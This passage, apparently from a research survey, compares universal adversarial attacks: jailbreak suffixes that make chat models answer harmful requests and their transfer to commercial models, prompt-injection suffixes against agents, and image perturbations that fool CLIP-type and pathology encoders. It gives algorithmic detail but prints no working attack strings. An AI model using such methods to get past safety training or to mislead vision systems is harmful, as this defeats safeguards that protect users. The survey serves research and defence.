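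They solved this by searching over the input of a text generator, a network that turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. The vector can change in small steps, so projected gradient descent works again. A limit on how far it may move from its starting point keeps the phrases fluent.

Fluency made the attack somewhat weaker. Eight-word triggers reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 27.0% on positive reviews and from 82.6% to 8.6% on negative ones, while the 2019 method reduced it to 15.5% and 2.9% respectively. Human raters judged the new triggers more natural 78% of the time. But when they saw whole texts with a trigger attached, they rated only 44% as natural, compared with 83% of unaltered texts and 23% of texts with triggers from the 2019 method.

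Song and colleagues' triggers cut the victim's accuracy by 14 to 51 percentage points when transferred between BERT, a transformer, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The loss depended on the direction of transfer and the sentiment. Transfer between two LSTMs trained on different datasets cut accuracy by 18 to 34 points. This second result goes beyond what Wallace and colleagues had shown, because the surrogate and victim had learned from different datasets, although both datasets were film reviews.

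Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, returned to the 2019 search but allowed only common grammatical patterns and penalised phrases with low probability under GPT-2. Accuracy fell from 91% to 4% on positive reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative ones. These results can't be fairly compared with the apparently weaker ones of Song and colleagues, because Arockiaraj and colleagues did not ban sentiment words. Their triggers are phrases of harsh criticism or high praise, which could reasonably change a human reader's judgement too. Even words picked from a random sample cut accuracy on positive reviews to 11%. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not test transfer.

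### The 2024 test on thirteen open models

The dispute over transfer is mostly about chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues reported that suffixes computed on open models also made commercial chat models comply with such requests.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how reliably this happens, using 13 open models as victims. They computed three suffixes on each of 21 surrogates or groups of surrogates, 63 in total. An automatic classifier judged whether each response was harmful. Their measure was the rise in the attack success rate,

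ΔASR = max(0, ASR with suffix − ASR without suffix),

where ASR is the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful response. The subtraction matters because some models comply without any attack. Koala-7B, for example, gave harmful responses to 32% of the requests in one benchmark with no suffix at all.

Six of the models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse responses. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and one Starling model, suffixes from the surrogate groups used in 2023 had an average ΔASR of zero. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference training, but OpenChat-3.5, which also had none, resisted them. Suffixes also failed to transfer between Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, two sizes of the same model.

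Part of the reason is that the attack often failed on the surrogate itself. Suffixes computed directly on Llama2-13B had an average ΔASR of only 4 percentage points on that model. Testing a suffix that barely works on its own surrogate provides little evidence of whether a successful one would transfer. The experiment did not establish that these models share a vulnerability, let alone an adversarial input.

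The gap between alignment methods could come from differences between the underlying models. To control for this, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned one base model, Llama2-7B, on three different sets of example responses and compared the results with Meta's preference-trained version. Without suffixes, the fine-tuned models gave harmful responses to between 0.2% and 4.8% of requests on average, and Meta's version to none. With suffixes, all three were much more vulnerable than Meta's version. This included a model trained on responses written by Meta's version, which had learned to refuse harmful requests but had not gained the same resistance to suffixes.

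This is good evidence that a model can refuse ordinary harmful requests and still be easy to attack. It is weaker evidence that preference optimisation itself causes the resistance, because Meta's training may also have included much more safety data.

Many of these suffixes were universal over inputs but not over models. Meade and colleagues computed each suffix on 25 requests, then tried it on 25 new ones and on four other benchmarks. On fine-tuned models, suffixes that worked on the original requests usually worked on new ones too, even on quite different subjects.

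The 2023 and 2024 findings are less contradictory than the papers' titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claimed that most searches fail to find a suffix that works on most other models, not that no such suffix exists. A single successful suffix can show that transfer is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires testing suffixes from many searches on many victim models and counting the failures.

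### What predicts success on a new prompt or model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked why some suffixes transfer and others do not. For each of four open models, they computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts, then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 prompts, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

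Their explanation relies on the refusal direction, a vector that earlier researchers had found by averaging a model's internal activations on harmful prompts and subtracting the average on harmless ones. Adding this vector to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes refusals of harmful ones less common. Let r be the refusal direction, a the activation for a prompt alone and b the activation for the same prompt with a suffix. Ball and colleagues measured three quantities:

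- The prompt's alignment with refusal is a · r.
- The suffix's push away from refusal is a · r − b · r.
- The sideways shift is the length of the part of b − a that is perpendicular to r.

For example, if r = (1, 0), a = (5, 2) and b = (2, 6), the alignment is 5, the push is 5 − 2 = 3, and the sideways shift is 6 − 2 = 4.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of success from all three quantities together and allows for some prompts and suffixes generally succeeding more often than others. The first four columns of the table cover transfer between prompts on one model, and the last covers transfer between models. Positive numbers mean success becomes more likely as the quantity grows.

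| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Each coefficient is for an increase of one standard deviation. When the other quantities are at their averages, such an increase in the push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 (e^3.05) on Qwen but only about 3 on Llama 3.2. The sideways shift had a small effect whose sign differed between models. Similarity of meaning between the original prompt and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success.

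The push is a strong predictor, but it measures how far a suffix moves the model away from its usual internal response to harmful requests, so a large push and a harmful answer may be two signs of the same change. Ball and colleagues also intervened by rewording prompts to alter their alignment with refusal. Success fell as alignment rose, as they expected, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2).

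Ball and colleagues have much less evidence on transfer between models, from one pair of models with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. So few of Qwen's suffixes succeeded on Llama 3.2 that no predictor in the regression was significant. The results therefore mostly explain why one suffix works on many prompts, not why it works on many models.

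### Measurements on newer models in 2026

Results from 2026 vary widely with the kind of attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers AI agents, which may read instructions planted by an attacker. The researchers computed suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested them on seven other models, using only cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B. This avoids the problem of weak surrogates in the 2024 test. Success rates were about 22% to 36% within the Qwen family but below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, suffixes made for a single task succeeded 1.9% of the time and universal ones 7.7%.

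*JailBound* (2026) reports much higher rates for attack prompts computed on another Qwen model: 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. The three target models were about a year old when the paper appeared. One set of figures is for an attack that tries to make an agent follow planted instructions, and the other is for an attack that tries to obtain harmful answers. Together they show that low transfer for one kind of attack does not guarantee low transfer for another.

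The definition of success can change measured transfer rates just as much. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested attack prompts across four generations of Google's Gemma models. The prompts produced harmful answers 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were made for, but 1.4% to 7.9% on the others. An earlier version counted every response that was not a refusal as a success. By that count, transfer into Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 was between 44% and 52%, although most of those responses were harmless.

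Even a small change to a model can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that suffixes computed on three base models never succeeded on versions adapted with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters. By contrast, *SlotGCG* (2026) reports that universal suffixes computed on one small open model transfer effectively to several closed ones. *SEAL* (2026) also finds that some triggers computed on open models remain effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. It suggests that triggers transfer better when the surrogate is harder to fool, which agrees with the asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

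A fixed text can also be universal across the tasks of a single model. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a document by choosing among set options. They searched for one suffix per dataset, using ten documents and only the probabilities Jev returned, and excluded words that named the subject of the question. Across nine datasets, the suffixes reversed Jev's answer on 114 (43%) of 264 new documents that it had previously answered correctly and confidently. A neutral note of the same kind reversed none.

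Liu and colleagues then moved each suffix to the other eight datasets, each with its own question. The average success rate over the 72 pairs was 18%. One suffix, found with a question about whether papers concerned computer science, reversed 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets, including one where the question was whether news stories were about sport. A classifier built for a single task doesn't have this weakness, because it has no second task to attack. All 72 pairs used the same model, so the result is not evidence of transfer between models.

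## Perturbations that degrade many image-text encoders, 2023 to 2026

The image classifiers in the 2017 experiments were separate networks, each trained for its own task. By 2023, many developers downloaded CLIP or a similar encoder and added smaller components on top, instead of training an image model for each product. For example, the vision-language models OpenFlamingo-3B and LLaVA-7B contain the same OpenAI encoder, and MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 share an encoder from the EVA-CLIP series.

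A perturbation that corrupts one encoder's embeddings may disrupt every product that uses that encoder. This involves no transfer between encoders, although it can look like universality across models, because the attacker computed the perturbation on the encoder those products share. The attacks of 2023 to 2025 differ mainly in how well they work on encoders that the attacker never used.

### A patch for a shared encoder

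In *AdvCLIP*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the first universal attack on CLIP. They trained a generator network to turn fixed random noise into a small visible patch, which they pasted into the bottom right corner of every image. The generator's loss pushed the embedding of the patched image away from the embeddings of the original image and its caption. The loss also changed which images were close to each other in the embedding space, because moving each image a little did not reliably break the tasks built on the encoder.

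Zhou and colleagues then trained classifiers on top of five CLIP encoders and attacked each classifier with a patch computed on its encoder. Patches computed from one set of web photographs lowered accuracy by 43 to 73 percentage points, depending on the dataset, averaged over the five encoders. The attacker did not need to know the classifier's task. Each encoder got its own patch, so these results are evidence that the encoders share a vulnerability, not that a patch transfers between them.

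Huang and colleagues later tested two AdvCLIP patches on nine CLIP-type encoders. The average relative success rates, meaning the share of the original score lost, were only 3.1% and 2.8%. The nine include both surrogates, the encoders used to make the patches, and a strong result on a surrogate alone would have raised the average above these figures. Either the averages exclude the surrogates, or the patches failed even on the surrogates under the new test conditions.

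### Two attacks tested on unseen models

Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, used a faint pattern over the whole image instead of a patch, changing each pixel value by at most 12/255. Their method, ETU, also moves the altered image's embedding away from those of the original image and its caption. To avoid overfitting to the surrogate model, they cropped random pieces of the perturbation, enlarged each to full size and optimised it as a perturbation in its own right.

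Researchers computed one perturbation on CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using photographs from the Flickr30K collection. They then tested whether it stopped models from matching photographs from another collection, MSCOCO, to their captions. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on ViT-B/16 itself, 79% and 72% on two convolutional CLIP encoders, and 45% and 43% on two other CLIP transformers. The rates were lowest, at 34% and 32%, on TCL and ALBEF, which also learned from image-text pairs but have different training objectives and extra layers that combine image and text.

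The new techniques helped most where transfer was already easy. They raised attack success on the convolutional ResNet-50 encoder from 67% to 79% compared with only pushing the embeddings apart, but made no difference on ViT-L/14, the largest transformer tested. Transfer to a different task, image captioning, was also weak, with BLIP's score falling 13%, from 131.4 to 114.8.

Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, turned CLIP's own training method against it. CLIP's loss raises the share of an image's total score that goes to its own caption. Their method, C-PGC, trains a generator to lower that share by minimising

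L = log( S_own / (S_own + S_far) ),

where S_own is the altered image's summed score with its own captions, and S_far its summed score with captions chosen for being especially far from the original image. Each score is the exponential of a cosine divided by the temperature, as in CLIP's training. A second term pushes the altered image's embedding away from the original.

In tests on six models that had to find an image's caption, C-PGC perturbations had an average success rate of 89% against the model used to make them. When they were transferred to a different model, the average over the thirty pairs was 36%, ranging from 15% to 66%. ETU averaged 21% on the same pairs, but the comparison is uneven because C-PGC also replaced one word in every caption, while ETU changed only the image. Huang and colleagues later compared only the image perturbations from the two methods, on other tasks and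 encoders. The best versions averaged 51.6% for C-PGC and 49.8% for ETU, so much of C-PGC's earlier lead may have come from the replaced word.

Fang and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget. The attack lost most of its strength at 4/255, and raising the budget from 12/255 to 16/255 made it only slightly stronger. They chose 12/255, as ETU had, and the larger experiment that followed used the same budget.

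### X-Transfer and its pool of surrogates

Both 2024 attacks relied on one surrogate at a time. In X-Transfer, Huang and colleagues computed a single perturbation on a large pool of public encoders, then tested it on encoders outside the pool. They minimised

(1/k) Σᵢ E[ cos( fᵢ(x + v), fᵢ(x) ) ], with ‖v‖∞ ≤ 12/255,

where f₁ to f_k are the image encoders in use at a given step and E is the average over images. A low average means that the perturbation has disturbed most of the encoders.

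The formula averages cosines, which are single numbers whatever the encoder's design or training loss. The embeddings themselves can't be averaged across encoders when they have different numbers of entries, such as 512 and 1,024.

Running 64 encoders at every step would be expensive, so X-Transfer uses only a few at a time. It borrows a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler should favour machines that have paid well but also keep trying the neglected ones. The upper-confidence-bound rule gives encoder i the score

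Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ ),

where Rᵢ is a running average of the encoder's recent cosines, nᵢ is the number of times the rule has chosen it, and n is the total number of choices so far. A high cosine counts as a high payout here, so the rule favours encoders that the perturbation does not yet fool. The second term favours encoders that the rule has seldom chosen.

The numbers in this example are invented, with n = 100.

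| Encoder | Running average cosine | Times chosen | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 40 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.60 | 40 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.30 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

If the next step uses two encoders, they will be B, which still resists the perturbation, and C, which has had fewer turns. Each step then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and add the current perturbation v.
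2. Choose the k encoders with the highest scores.
3. Measure how similar each chosen encoder's embeddings are before and after the change, and update its running average.
4. Update v with one step of projected gradient descent on the average cosine, with a step size of 0.5/255.

Huang and colleagues built pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders and used 4, 8 and 16 of them per step. The smallest pool held four encoders from each of four design families, two convolutional and two transformer. They attacked five OpenAI encoders and four from other developers, none of which was in any pool.

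### Results on nine unseen encoders

The table gives relative success rates in percent, averaged over the nine victim models. The average covers only the first eight rows, which are classification tasks. C-PGC had the highest average of the earlier attacks.

| Dataset | C-PGC | 1 surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 82.9 | 88.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
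| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 70.2 | 72.3 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 63.7 | 72.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 87.6 |
| Food | 51.3 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 37.9 | 27.6 | 50.7 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 38.1 | 26.3 | 52.1 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| ImageNet | 40.4 | 31.2 | 56.0 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| STL10 (everyday objects) | 28.2 | 19.2 | 46.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |
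| **Average** | **51.6** | **48.4** | **69.2** | **73.6** | **75.6** |
| Finding an image's caption (MSCOCO) | 43.8 | 42.3 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 71.8 |

With one surrogate, the simple cosine loss did about as well as earlier, more elaborate attacks. Going from one surrogate to sixteen added 21 points, and each doubling after that added less. X-Transfer also beat the earlier attacks on each of the nine victim encoders, so its lead does not come from a few weak ones.

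The average understates the benefit of pooling on harder datasets. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a rate of 87.6% is close to what guessing would give. Other attacks also scored high on the first three datasets. Meta-UAP, whose perturbation came from three ordinary ImageNet classifiers and no image-text encoder, reached 93.4% on CIFAR-100, possibly because CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide and contain little detail to compete with the perturbation. Over the other five datasets, one surrogate averages 31%, C-PGC 39% and the pool of 64 encoders 66%.

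The models' wrong answers often concentrated on one label. With the perturbation, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labeled 99.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures "ray", the fish, and 87.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures "ship". On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the most common label was "jay", at only 18.0%. Nearly a third of the scene photographs were labeled "cheese factory". The attack had no target label, so this pattern resembles the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw in ordinary classifiers.

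Many of the perturbations look like buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless text. Huang and colleagues suspected that this reflected the encoders' training data, so they repeated the attack with four encoders adapted to satellite and aerial photographs. The new perturbations looked like aerial photographs, even when the attack used ordinary ImageNet pictures. Replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO in the optimisation lowered the average success rate for the 16-encoder pool only slightly, from 69.2% to 65.4%.

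Success also grew with pool size when Huang and colleagues used visible patches, averaging 49.9%, 55.9% and 96.0% for the three pools. But as the pool grew, they also cut the penalty on patch size to two thirds and then one third of its initial value, which allowed larger patches. The jump to 96.0% therefore cannot be credited to the extra surrogates alone. The perturbations in the table avoid this problem because they all had the same 12/255 budget.

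### Variety in the pool, or a clever choice from it?

Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 achieved nearly nine tenths of X-Transfer's gain over a single surrogate. Random choice at each step gave 66.9%, an increase of 18.5 points. The upper-confidence-bound rule, which uses a reward to steer the search toward encoders that still resist the perturbation, gave 69.2%, an increase of 20.8 points. A simpler rule that used the same reward half the time and chose at random otherwise gave 69.0%. Huang and colleagues nevertheless credit X-Transfer's success mainly to the reward.

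The rule does not explain the savings in computing time either. X-Transfer took 0.3 GPU-days with one encoder per step and 8.0 with all sixteen, and the one-encoder version did nearly as well. Random choice should save about as much time, since it also runs only a few encoders at each step.

The gain apparently depends on both a varied pool of surrogates and a loss that can make use of it. When Huang and colleagues combined the same pool and selection rule with ETU's loss, the average was 48.2%, slightly below the 49.8% that ETU achieved with one surrogate. The experiment does not show which part of ETU's loss prevented a gain.

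Transfer also depends on the kind of surrogate. Perturbations from transformers transferred to convolutional encoders, as they had in the ETU tests, but those from convolutional encoders transferred poorly to transformers. C-PGC showed the same asymmetry, with 66% from a CLIP transformer to a convolutional CLIP encoder and 41% in the other direction. The selection rule chose transformers most often, especially large ones trained on varied data, which were also the hardest to fool.

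It is less clear how much variety the pool gains as it grows from 16 to 64 encoders, because some of the added encoders are near-duplicates. For example, the pool of 32 includes three pairs labeled as checkpoints from epochs 31 and 32 of training on the same data. This duplication may be one reason the gains shrink.

Other pool members are closely related to the victims. Four of the nine victims share both a training method and a dataset with at least one member of the largest pool. One SigLIP victim's relative first appears in the pool of 32, and one MetaCLIP victim's relatives first appear in the pool of 64. Part of the improvement could come from these relatives rather than from a perturbation that works on more kinds of encoder. The five OpenAI victims are a stricter test, because OpenAI trained them on a private dataset that no pool member used.

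Despite these reservations, X-Transfer provides much better evidence of universality across models than the earlier attacks. The same fixed perturbation substantially degraded nine encoders that were not used to make it, including the five that were not closely related to any encoder in the pool. But the finding applies to CLIP-type encoders with ordinary training, and the perturbation did far less damage to encoders trained to resist attacks.

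### From encoders to vision-language models

Huang and colleagues also applied their perturbations to four vision-language models, which pass an encoder's output to a language model. The table gives relative success rates in percent for the 64-encoder perturbation. The first two columns show the loss in caption quality, and the other two show the loss in accuracy on questions about pictures. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, and VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind people.

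| Model | MSCOCO captions | Flickr30K captions | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 |

The sixteen cells average 38%, half the figure for classification. BLIP2 averages 59% and MiniGPT-4 19%, although they have the same image encoder, so the encoder's weakness does not determine how badly the whole model fails. The two models connect the encoder to different language models and take images at different resolutions. Huang and colleagues had to enlarge the perturbation from 224 pixels to 364 for BLIP2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4, which may have weakened it to different degrees.

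More surrogates did not always help. On VizWiz, the perturbation made with 64 encoders did worse than the one made with 32 on all four models, and on MiniGPT-4 it also did worse than a perturbation made with a single ordinary classifier, which scored 8.7%. In captioning, however, success rose with every increase in pool size on all four models.

In the published examples, the attacked models often described a photograph as a book or album cover with a nonsensical title. LLaVA still mentioned the river in one landscape but described it as a picture on a book cover, next to a building. The perturbation had added content without removing all of the original. The added content fits the building-and-text patterns that people see in the perturbation, although CLIP's labels for the altered images seldom relate to buildings.

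The attack can also target a chosen description. Huang and colleagues maximised the cosine similarity between altered images and a fixed text, for each of ten texts, then added the text to each dataset's list of labels. With the 64-encoder pool, the nine unseen victim models chose the added text for 80.4% of images on average and for 57.2% on ImageNet. By contrast, the targeted "sea lion" perturbation that Zhang, Benz and colleagues tried on ordinary classifiers in 2020 rarely produced its label on a different kind of network.

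The vision-language models followed the chosen text less closely. The average word overlap between their captions and the target ranged from 11 to 18 out of 100 across the four models. Word overlap is a strict measure, because a caption can match much of the target's meaning but few of its words. When the target was "a great white shark flying over a bridge", three of the four models described a shark over a city or in its sky.

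### One surrogate and a chosen label

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, attacked ordinary classifiers using CLIP as the only surrogate. Their method, UnivIntruder, needs some public images and the list of labels the victim can output, but no access to the victim or its training data. For ImageNet, they removed all images of ImageNet classes from the public set.

CLIP scores images against any text, while an ordinary classifier chooses from a fixed list. To imitate that choice, UnivIntruder compares directions of change. If f is CLIP's image encoder and g its text encoder, the change in the image is

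D = f(x + v) − f(x),

and the change in the text, from the image's real label y to the target t, is

Dₜ = g(t) − g(y).

For a photograph of a dog and the target "hen", the perturbation should move the image embedding in roughly the direction that leads from the text "dog" to the text "hen". The method also computes the direction from "dog" to every other label on the victim's list, and trains the perturbation so that the change in the image embedding aligns more closely with the target's direction than with the others. Subtracting the original embeddings removes features that the public images share, such as a colour tint.

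A perturbation aimed at "hen" made 23 ImageNet classifiers give that label to 69.7% of images, averaged over seven network families, and "hen" was among the top five labels in 95.5% of cases. The budget was 32/255, nearly three times that of X-Transfer and large enough that the changes are usually visible. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 96.3% at 32/255 to 71.1% at 16/255. The title also overstates what one perturbation can do, because Xu and colleagues computed a separate one for each dataset and target.

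UnivIntruder succeeds with one surrogate rather than the varied pool that X-Transfer needs, and gets variety by randomly rotating, shifting, resizing, flipping and partly covering the altered images at every step. Without these random transformations, its success rate on the ImageNet ResNets dropped from 77.6% to 2.4%. Leaving out the other labels reduced it to 20.4%, and comparing plain embeddings instead of directions reduced it to 66.8%.

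Three earlier targeted attacks averaged between 9% and 28% with the same CLIP surrogate, so CLIP alone does not explain the result either. One of them, CGNC, reached 66.9% with a surrogate trained on ImageNet, almost as much as UnivIntruder. UnivIntruder's main advance is that the attacker no longer needs a surrogate trained on the victim's data. It also averaged 65.0% with ImageBind and 51.5% with SigLIP, two other public encoders.

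Xu and colleagues then submitted 100 altered ImageNet photographs to commercial services, at 16/255 and with "hen" as the only target. The results depend on what counts as success:

| Model | Named only the hen | Named the hen and the real object | Counted as success | Noticed an artificial overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 28% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 30% | 64% | 10% |
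| GPT-4o | 16% | 38% | 54% | 24% |

An answer that mentions both the real object and a hen is a milder failure than one that mentions only a hen. If only the second kind counts as a failure, GPT-4o's failure rate falls from 54% to 16%. All three models are now several generations old. On four image search services, the rates ranged from 53% for Google to 84% for Baidu, but these include results for objects that only resembled the target or belonged to a similar category.

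The commercial tests are evidence that one perturbation can affect systems very different from its surrogate, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because a different target might transfer better or worse. Xu and colleagues tried five more targets on CIFAR-10 at the larger budget, and the averages ranged from 90% to 98%.

### Seven encoders for tissue images

Diagnostic tools in medicine also share encoders. Developers build them on pathology foundation models, which are encoders trained on large numbers of tissue images. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven of these models, none of which has a matching text encoder. Their loss is much like X-Transfer's and lowers the cosine similarity between an image's embeddings before and after the perturbation is added.

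Computing a perturbation on one encoder, UNI2-h, from 900 image patches took about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. A simple classifier on top of each encoder then sorted new patches into nine tissue types. With a budget of 20/255, accuracy on UNI2-h fell to 12.27%, roughly what guessing among nine equally common types would give. The damage varied on encoders that were not used to compute the perturbation, with accuracy falling from 97.23% to 25.52% on Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% on Prov-GigaPath.

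Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect on any of the seven models, so the structure of the perturbation caused the damage. The same perturbation did less damage on a different collection of images, with six tumour types, where it lowered accuracy by about 20% across the models.

Wang and colleagues also tested pools of surrogates, switching to a randomly chosen member every eight steps. As the pool grew, the perturbation damaged encoders outside it more evenly and did less damage to each encoder inside it. This supports the view that a varied pool favours weaknesses that encoders share, even without X-Transfer's selection rule. Randomly hiding parts of the input and weakening the attention mechanism during optimisation had a similar effect. Without these techniques, the perturbation harmed its own surrogate more and other encoders less.

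The seven encoders have limited variety. Five come from two developers, and all seven are vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares before processing it. The perturbations often show a visible grid that lines up with those squares. Wang and colleagues expect the attack to work on convolutional encoders with minor changes, but they left that test to future work.

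## Images that match almost every query, 2010 to 2026

Most attacks on CLIP-type encoders between 2023 and 2025 pushed an image's embedding away from its correct position. An attacker can also move the embedding to a point close to thousands of captions at once, which makes the image a hub. If someone adds a hub to an image search engine's collection, the engine may return it for unrelated queries, such as ones about dogs, bridges and birthday cakes.

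### Natural hubs

Hubs, the few items that are close matches for many others, also arise without an attacker. Researchers had noticed them in music search, speech recognition and fingerprint identification. A music recommender with this problem suggests the same songs repeatedly and never suggests some of the rest. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) traced the effect to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

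They began by counting. List the k nearest neighbours of every point in a collection, and let N_k(x) be the number of lists that include x. Each point's list has k places, so the counts always average k. Hubs affect the shape of the distribution, which Radovanović and colleagues measured by its skewness,

S = E[ (N_k − μ)³ ] / σ³,

where μ is the mean count and σ the standard deviation. The skewness is large when a few points have counts far above the rest. The table gives its value for 10,000 random points, with k = 5 and ordinary straight-line distance.

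| Dimensions | Coordinates spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Coordinates from a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

In three dimensions, the most popular points appear in about a dozen lists, but in 100 dimensions, with normally distributed coordinates, some appear in several hundred.

The hubs are the points near the middle. For any point a, the average squared distance to the points xᵢ of a collection is

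average of ‖a − xᵢ‖² = ‖a − m‖² + V,

where m is the mean of the collection and V is the average squared distance of its points from m. A point close to m is therefore closer than average to everything else, in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions this advantage rarely matters, because most points have some neighbours that happen to lie very near them. In high dimensions all the distances are similar, so a small advantage can decide which point is nearest.

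Radovanović and colleagues illustrate this with two points in normally distributed data, one at the typical distance from the centre and one two standard deviations closer. In 100 dimensions, those distances are about 10.0 and 8.6. The average distance to the other points is then about 14.1 for the typical point and 13.1 for the closer one. Individual distances have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so a difference of 1.0 is substantial. They proved that this difference keeps growing with the number of dimensions.

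Real collections behave much the same way. Across 50 datasets, skewness correlated at 0.62 with the number of dimensions and at 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the data vary. Real data tend to form clusters, and hubs usually lay near the centre of a cluster rather than the centre of the whole collection.

Cosine similarity with normally distributed points was the one combination in the random data that produced no hubs. These points are spread evenly in all directions from the origin, so no single direction is close to most of them. An encoder's embeddings are spread less evenly, so an attacker can aim for a direction that is close to many of them.

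### Master fingerprints

The first deliberate hubs of this kind were fingerprints. In a dictionary attack on a password, the attacker tries common passwords instead of guessing one person's. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) did the equivalent with master fingerprints. These are real or synthetic prints that happen to match those of many people, so an attacker who has one does not need a copy of anyone's finger.

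Earlier researchers had generated synthetic master prints only as sets of features, but Bontrager and colleagues produced complete images. They first trained a generator network on real fingerprints, so that it turned a list of numbers into a plausible print. They then used an evolutionary search to vary those numbers and keep the prints that a fingerprint recogniser matched to the most people. The search used only the recogniser's output and needed no gradients. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2018, and researchers later adopted both the name and the search method when they made the first master images for CLIP.

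### The direction closest to all queries

Some simple algebra shows where an attacker should aim. Let q₁ to q_N be the embeddings of N text queries, each scaled to length 1, and let m be their mean. If an image has embedding u, also of length 1, its average cosine similarity to the queries is

(1/N) Σᵢ u · qᵢ = u · m = ‖m‖ cos(u, m).

This is largest when u points in the same direction as m, and the average then equals ‖m‖, the length of the mean. No image can do better on average, whatever it shows. The length depends on how similar the queries are to one another:

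‖m‖² = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · qⱼ = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) s,

where s is the average cosine between two different queries. For large N, ‖m‖ is close to √s. Because of the square root, even weak similarity between queries allows a much stronger similarity to their centre. If two queries have an average cosine of 0.04, the best direction averages 0.2, and if they have 0.25, it averages 0.5. The same algebra applies to a text that has to score well against many images.

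Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, published the numbers needed to check this for ImageBind, which encodes six kinds of data, including images, text and sound. The average cosine between two texts was 0.219, so the formula gives √0.219 = 0.468 for the centre, and they measured 0.454. The formula is exact when both figures come from the same set of texts, so the small difference is probably due to sampling.

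Photographs and their own captions had an average cosine of only 0.311. The centre of the texts is therefore closer to a typical caption than the caption's own photograph is. Zhang and colleagues altered images until their average cosine with the captions reached 0.392, which is higher than the average for true matches. At that value, the images' embeddings are about 30 degrees from the centre of the texts.

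To rank first in a search, the hub has to outscore every image in the collection, so beating the average is not enough. For about half of the captions in the test, some wrong photograph already outscored the right one. The measured rankings are therefore better evidence than the averages.

An attacker does not know which queries people will type, but can estimate m from a sample of n similar ones. An image aimed exactly at the sample's mean should have an average cosine with new queries of about

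s / √( 1/n + (1 − 1/n) s ).

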